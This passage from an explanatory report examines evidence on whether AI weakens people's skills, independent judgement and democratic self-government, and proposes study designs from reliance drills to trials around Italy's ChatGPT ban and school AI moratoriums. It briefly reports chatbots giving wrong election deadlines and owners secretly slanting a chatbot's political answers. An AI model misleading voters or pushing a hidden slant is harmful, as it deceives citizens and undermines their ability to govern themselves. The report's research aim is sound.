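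ISD, a research organisation, found a similar rate in its audit *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It classified 6% of answers to general questions in English as inaccurate and 6% as outdated, and another 16% as incomplete or unclear. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that these questions are hard for chatbots partly because US voting rules differ between states and even counties, and change from one election to the next. A chatbot may therefore give a deadline from the previous year or from another state.

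These tests count wrong answers, but they don't measure how many votes were lost because of them. Some people who got a wrong deadline will have seen the right one on a poster or an official website. The tests also don't show how often voters would have been wrong without AI, and neighbours and old web pages can be wrong too. But a popular chatbot can repeat its mistake to thousands of people. Election officials could reduce this risk by publishing the rules in a form that chatbots can read reliably, and companies could have their chatbots send voters to the official page instead of answering from memory.

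Americans seem to recognise that AI is better at explaining things than at establishing what is true. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, but only 22% thought it would make it easier to know which information about the government is true. Just 20% said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

### Corrections and common ground

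AI's ability to change minds can also make people better informed. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Believers often have detailed arguments that a friend can't answer, and an AI system can respond to each one.

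These corrections depend on people trusting the system. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they had been led to see it as politically biased. An owner who slants a chatbot may therefore weaken its ability to correct false beliefs, even on subjects where its answers are accurate. The same techniques can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the experiments on corrections show only what AI can do when it is instructed to tell the truth.

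Self-government also requires people who disagree to find decisions they can accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built an AI mediator for this, the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one with the most predicted support. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

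The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and afterwards the groups were less divided. The best statements included the minority's objections as well as the majority's view. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population produced similar results. But the system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false, and no authority had to act on the groups' conclusions.

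AI has also helped people discuss divisive subjects with each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages during online political arguments. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side changed its position on the policy, which is reassuring because slanted writing assistants can shift opinions.

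In a larger trial outside the laboratory in 2025, officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for the area's future. Nearly 8,000 people took part online, where they submitted about 4,000 ideas and voted on them more than a million times. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit then sorted the ideas and summarised where people agreed. Few town meetings attract so many people, but participants chose to take part, so the results may not represent residents who did not. People may also avoid such exercises because of the AI. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse.

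### Legislators and officials

Politicians and civil servants also use AI. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a law that would stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the draft without telling his colleagues where it came from, and the 36-member council passed it unanimously. After it became law, he revealed that ChatGPT had drafted it. The council's president first called this a dangerous precedent, then said such use would become a trend.

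The councillors were still answerable to residents, who could read the law, complain about it and vote them out. Legislators regularly vote on texts written by staff and lobbyists, and this one was short enough for anyone to check. But a councillor who knows that a lobbyist wrote a bill can ask what the lobbyist wants. Rosário's colleagues couldn't ask the equivalent question about ChatGPT, or look for its typical mistakes, because they didn't know it was involved.

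In 2025 the Scottish Government used AI more openly, to analyse responses to a public consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult, a tool developed by the UK government, sorted more than 2,000 responses by theme. Officials checked its work, and the UK government reported that the results were nearly identical to human analysts' results. Scottish ministers remained responsible for deciding what to do about the procedures.

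A tool like this could strengthen self-government if it let officials read consultations that they would otherwise skim, but it could weaken self-government if they stopped reading the responses. A nurse who describes a rare complication that nobody else has mentioned may matter more than 500 people who make the same general point. A summary by theme might leave her out even if it closely agrees with human analysts on the main themes. A minister who decides from the summary is still answerable to voters, but both the minister and the voters may be unaware of what the summary left out.

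### Whether self-government has declined

These studies measure conditions that support self-government, such as accurate information, independent sources and officials who have to answer for their decisions. None shows a decline in self-government itself. Showing one would require evidence that citizens had become worse at choosing policies that serve their aims, or at removing leaders and reversing decisions that had failed. The closest anyone has come is asking people how they would vote after talking to an AI system.

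Democracies depend on people persuading one another, so a change of opinion isn't in itself a loss of self-government. If a voter learns from a chatbot that a tax cut would close her local hospital, and changes her vote because of it, she is governing herself better. The change is worrying if the claim was false, if someone had secretly slanted the answer, or if one side controls the chatbot and the other can't reply. The persuasion experiments give some evidence of false claims, and the Grok episodes give some evidence of secret slanting. Control by one side is mostly a risk for the future. The United Nations panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability, but it doesn't report that this has happened.

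The 37-country study shows weak self-government affecting AI, not AI weakening democracy, because governments in the countries with the least press freedom controlled the media long before chatbots existed. But AI could make that weakness harder to escape. Someone who distrusts the state newspaper may ask a foreign chatbot instead, expecting an independent answer, and get the newspaper's view without attribution.

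Democracies have ways to catch such problems, and they worked in the easiest case. In May 2025, users and journalists noticed Grok's strange answers within hours, and xAI then published the chatbot's instructions so that outsiders could check them. Velez and colleagues suggest regular independent audits that ask chatbots the same political questions over time and look for changes in the answers. Audits can reveal a slant, but someone also needs the power to make the company correct it. A slower loss of influence, such as gradual disempowerment, might never appear in a chatbot's answers.

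## Study designs that could detect lasting loss

A person who struggles on her first day without AI may have lost a skill, or she may only need a week to get back into practice. To tell which, researchers need to follow people for longer than most studies have. Bengio and colleagues list the shortage of long-term studies among the main gaps in the evidence, along with the lack of an agreed measure of autonomy, independent researchers' limited access to usage data, and the lack of any method for detecting effects on a whole society.

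The lack of a measure of autonomy is the least serious of these gaps, because a study can test competence without measuring autonomy. Better study designs could greatly reduce the gaps in access and duration, but society-wide effects are much harder to detect.

### What would count for and against each claim

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Records and interviews show that AI replaces thinking people would otherwise have done | AI mostly replaces chores, or people spend the saved effort on harder problems |
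| Weakening | People randomly given AI do worse without it months later, and still lag after a refresher | Large trials rule out all but trivial losses, or a short refresher removes them |
| Spread | As AI use grows, more people make the same mistakes, and their ideas stay alike when they work alone | Mistakes stay as independent as before, or variety returns once people work alone |
| Self-governance | Places that adopt AI for reasons unrelated to politics become slower to notice and reverse bad decisions | Such places correct their mistakes as quickly as before, or more quickly |

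A study needs a precise estimate to show that AI does no meaningful harm. If a trial with 30 students in each group finds no difference, the true effect could still plausibly be as large as 0.5 standard deviations in either direction. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand the largest loss they would consider trivial, then run a study large enough to rule out anything bigger.

Few studies have tested the third claim by taking AI away. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes one in which 61 university students did creative tasks for seven days, with or without ChatGPT, and answered a follow-up a month later. The ChatGPT users' creative advantage disappeared when they lost access, but their ideas remained more alike. A larger study could also measure how often participants get the same questions wrong. If two people each get 10% of questions wrong independently, they will both be wrong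 on about 1%. A higher rate suggests a common cause, but that cause may be the difficulty of the questions rather than AI, so the study would need a comparison group without AI.

### Separating better work from greater skill

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses the term "stock–formation gap" for the difference between what researchers can observe about skills people already have (the stock) and about skills they are still acquiring (formation). Usage records cover millions of conversations, many of them with skilled workers, but don't measure how well people perform without AI. Learning experiments do test this, but rarely on more than about 1,000 people.

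Fan separates several variables that people often conflate when debating AI. *Y* is the quality of the work a person produces with AI. *K*₀ and *K*₁ are her unaided ability before and after a period of use, so the change in her ability is *K*₁ − *K*₀. *Z* is the kind of help the system offers, such as answers, hints or feedback. *A* is the share of the thinking she does herself. *Z* does not determine *A*, because a student can click through hints without thinking or study a finished answer line by line.

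Suppose a student's essay marks rise from 60 to 85 with AI, while her unaided score rises from 55 to 58. A similar classmate who works without AI improves from 55 to 65 unaided. The student has produced better work and lost no skill, but she has learned less than her classmate, whose unaided score rose by 7 more marks. A researcher who looked only at the student's own scores, with or without AI, would miss this.

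To connect usage records with skill, Fan proposes a "bridge study":

1. Recruit students who already use a chatbot for coursework and agree to share their conversations.
2. Test what they can do without AI.
3. Classify each exchange by topic and by who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting, and have people check a sample of the classifications.
4. Test the students again without AI on the same topics, both straight away and after a delay, and include unfamiliar problems.
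5. Compare the changes in skill between students who used AI in different ways.

Even if students who delegated more learned less, delegation might not be the cause, since weaker students may delegate more. Fan therefore adds an experiment that randomly assigns students to get answers, hints, feedback on their attempts or an evaluation of those attempts. The evidence of harm would be most convincing if the link between delegating and learning less held at several universities and the experiment produced the same result.

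Fan's pilot shows why the tests being compared have to match. The 181 university students in its data scored much higher on assignments with AI than in supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so Fan didn't attribute the gap to AI.

Consent is a bigger obstacle than the technology. Students who have AI write their essays have good reason to withhold their conversations or to use a different chatbot for those essays. Fan would let students refuse without penalty and would keep the records from anyone who grades or disciplines them. That should help, but the volunteers would probably still be more conscientious than average.

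### Testing whether people can still check a claim

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol for finding out whether people who check claims with AI can later check new ones without it. It randomly assigns them to one of four activities:

- An AI system gives its verdict and explanation first.
- An AI system shows evidence and asks for the person's own judgement before giving its verdict.
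- People practise checking claims without AI.
- People do something unrelated for the same length of time.

The researchers test everyone without AI before the activity begins. Right after the activity, people in the two AI groups judge new claims, with AI randomly available for some and not for others. A week or two later, everyone judges another set of new claims without AI. Finally, the researchers tell participants which claims were false.

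The protocol produces two measures. The "epistemic transfer effect" is the difference between two groups' scores on the delayed test. The "tool-removal cost" is how much better people do with AI than without it immediately after practice. In Trattner's invented example, the AI group and the group that practised alone both get 70% of the delayed answers right, while a group that did something unrelated gets 60%. Immediately after practice, the AI group scores 20 percentage points higher with AI than without it. These people depend on AI for their best performance, yet they learned as much as those who practised alone. A researcher who measured only the 20-point difference might wrongly conclude that AI had damaged their skills.

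Researchers need to compare people who used AI with the group that practised alone to tell whether AI took the place of better practice, and with the group that did something unrelated to tell whether the AI users learned anything from the exercise.

A real study that Trattner describes falls short of the protocol. It assigned 552 US adults to one of the two AI designs or to practice with sources, and 474 returned for a delayed test about eight days later. The group that saw the AI's verdict first was 88.6% accurate with AI and 69.2% accurate without it. But the trials with AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. On the delayed test, showing evidence first had no clear advantage, but the results were too imprecise to show that the two designs were equally good.

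A test after eight days also can't detect a loss that takes years to develop. To detect one, researchers would have to repeat the protocol with people who use AI throughout, such as professional fact-checkers, and test them every few months. They would also need to give the participants a refresher before retesting them.

### Reliance drills

Employers could collect some of this evidence during ordinary work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly adding mistakes to an AI system's output to see whether staff catch them. Companies test employees in a similar way when they send them fake scam emails.

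Suppose doctors use AI to draft replies to patients. Managers choose an important but not obvious mistake, such as a wrong dose, and assess the risks. The system then puts such a mistake into perhaps one draft in a thousand. If a doctor tries to send that draft, the software blocks it and tells her what she missed. Managers check that the drill harmed nobody, and respond to repeated failures with training or a change in procedure.

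At that rate, a doctor who sends 20 drafts a day would face about four drills a year. One who catches only 80% of errors would pass all four about 41% of the time, so a hospital would learn little about any one doctor. But with 200 doctors, it would get about 800 results a year, enough to notice if its staff were becoming less careful. To compare years fairly, it would have to keep the mistakes equally hard to spot.

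Doctors can also fail a drill for different reasons. A junior doctor who misses a wrong dose may never have known the right one, while a senior doctor may have known it but not checked. Only the second case fits Hunter and colleagues' definition of over-reliance, which is following AI's advice on a problem one would have solved better alone. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital would have to ask both doctors about similar doses without AI.

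Drills can also do harm. Staff may become anxious, reject good advice or switch to chatbots their employer can't monitor. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills when necessary. They would confine drills to training exercises where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command.

An employer could also take AI away entirely, which would test whether people can do the work rather than whether they notice mistakes. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea kept diaries while they avoided chatbots for four working days. They found web searches tiring, put tasks off and accepted lower standards in their writing, but they also understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people had organised their work around AI, not that they had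 lost skill. Four days is too short to tell whether they had. People who depend heavily on AI are also likely to avoid such studies, which would make losses look smaller than they are. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week.

### How many people a trial needs

Small lasting effects could still matter if they affect millions of people, but detecting them takes large trials. To look for a loss of 0.2 SD, about the size of the loss in the Turkish experiment, researchers might design a trial with an 80% chance of finding the loss if it exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none.

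1. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the two averages typically varies by √(2/*n*) SD through chance alone. This is its standard error.
2. To keep false alarms to 5%, researchers count a difference only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total.
4. So 0.2 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × (2.8/0.2)² = 392 people per group.

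Schools usually have to randomise whole classes, because pupils in the same room share a teacher and would share the AI. Classmates' scores are also more alike than those of pupils in different classes, so each extra classmate adds less information. The intra-class correlation measures this likeness. A value of 0.15 means that 15% of the variation in scores is between classes. With 25 pupils per class, the trial must be larger by a factor of

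1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6.

It therefore needs 392 × 4.6, or about 1,800 pupils per group. That is 73 classes in each group and 146 in all.

Dropout further raises the number of classes needed. If 20% of the pupils in every class miss the final test, the trial needs about 76 classes per group. If 20% of whole classes leave, it needs 92. If the pupils who struggle most without AI are the ones who leave, the results will be biased, and recruiting more pupils can't correct that.

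Pupils who ignore their assignment can increase the required sample size even more. If 80% of the AI group use AI but so do 30% of the other group, the gap in AI use is only 50 percentage points. A true effect of 0.2 SD would then appear as 0.1 SD, and detecting it would take four times as many pupils, over 7,000 per group. A good test at the start can reduce the number needed, by half if its scores explain half of the variation in later scores, both within and between classes.

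Most existing studies are far smaller. By the same formula, the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 students, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.39 SD or more. Hunter and colleagues suggest testing drills on about 150 medical students in three groups, but a study of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 SD or more. Fan cites a review in which only 21% of 56 studies met minimum requirements for statistical power.

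### Outages, national blocks and school bans

Sometimes many people lose access to AI at once, for reasons unrelated to their abilities. Researchers can then compare them with people who kept access.

Service outages are the most common of these events. In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT. When an outage begins at noon in London, most people in California are asleep, so researchers could compare how much office work fell in each place relative to an ordinary day. The comparison would fail if the outage also disrupted other websites people needed, as Cloudflare's did, or if people switched to another chatbot or did the work the next day. Researchers could use an outage of a few hours to measure how much work depends on AI that day, but not whether anyone has lost a skill.

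National blocks last longer. In spring 2023, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after Italy's data protection authority intervened. Researchers used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in countries that still had access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians released less software for two working days, then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which also covered a short period around the ban, found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced programmers seemed to do better without ChatGPT.

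Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%, and that beginners' output benefited most from having it. The two later papers disagree about beginners, perhaps because a few days are too short for a software project or because they measured output differently.

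Some Italians could have got around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, though Bonabi and colleagues found this unlikely to have changed their results much. A bigger problem is that ChatGPT was only four months old, so hardly anyone could have lost a skill through years of reliance. Using a new programming language also doesn't prove that a programmer has learned it, since ChatGPT may have written the code. A similar ban today would affect people who have used chatbots for years, but they would have many more chatbots to switch to.

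School bans last long enough to affect learning. In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI use by nearly 600,000 pupils up to 8th grade, or about age 14 (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for a year for its roughly 378,000 pupils (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

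Researchers could compare changes in New York City's scores with changes in other cities in the state, where pupils in grades 3 to 8 take the same state tests. This is better than comparing New York's 8th graders with its 9th graders, who are close in age but have moved to high school and take different exams. Researchers could similarly compare Los Angeles with nearby districts. The Los Angeles ban surprised even the school board, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026), so schools had little chance to change their teaching beforehand.

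Several things could spoil these comparisons:

- New York introduced limits on screen time together with the AI ban. K-12 Dive reports recommended caps of 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. If scores rise, nobody will know which policy was responsible. Los Angeles also restricted screen time that summer.
- City officials in New York admit they have little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). They are disabling AI features in 38 programs but hadn't named them when the policy came out. Researchers therefore can't easily compare schools that lost a lot of AI with schools that lost little.
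- Pupils can still use chatbots at home, where they do their homework. In the Chinese school panel, homework was where pupils seemed to hand over most of their work. If scores don't change, AI may be harmless, or pupils may have used it as much as before.

The cities could run a much better experiment when the year ends. If they decide to bring AI back, they could restore it first in randomly chosen schools and compare these with schools still waiting for it. Each district has many more classes than the 146 in the example above. New York could also choose the classrooms for its planned high-school pilots at random, though a study with few classrooms would detect only large effects.

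### Indicators for a whole society

To find out whether a country was becoming worse at governing itself, researchers would need measures that cover the whole population over many years, which even a perfect trial in schools would not provide.

Adult skills surveys are the most promising, because they already test people without AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests adults' reading, number skills and problem-solving in its Survey of Adult Skills. But its first two rounds began 11 years apart, in 2011 and 2022, so it may miss a rapid change. Between those rounds, literacy rose significantly in only two countries, Denmark and Finland, and fell in several others. Interviewers collected the second round's results before most people had used a chatbot much, so if scores fall again in the next round, the earlier decline may just have continued. Ageing, migration and changes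 in schooling also affect the averages.

A drop in the variety of people's news sources could warn of correlated error, but variety is hard to count. A woman who replaces five newspapers with one chatbot that draws on ten outlets has gone from five sources to either one or ten, depending on whether researchers count the chatbot or the outlets. Variety can also fall because local newspapers close or people move to social media, and both trends began long before ChatGPT.

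Civic participation is closer to self-government, but politics strongly affects it. Turnout in US midterm elections rose from about 37% of eligible voters in 2014 to about 50% in 2018, a larger change than we would expect from AI. AI also makes some kinds of participation easier to fake. If a council receives three times as many letters about a new road, residents may be taking more interest, or a few of them may be using chatbots to write dozens each. How long a government takes to correct a failed policy might be a better indicator, but people would have to agree on which policies had failed.

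A trend in any of these measures would be hard to attribute to AI, because no large group of otherwise similar people has gone without it. Countries that adopt AI quickly tend to be richer and better educated, so they would differ from slower adopters even without AI.

Researchers could get stronger evidence than a falling average by looking for a more specific pattern, as Fan does with individual students. If AI were responsible for a decline, skills that people often hand to it should fall more than those they rarely hand over, and the fall should begin earlier in groups that adopted AI earlier. But early adopters are often young, educated office workers, whose reading habits and jobs are also changing for other reasons.
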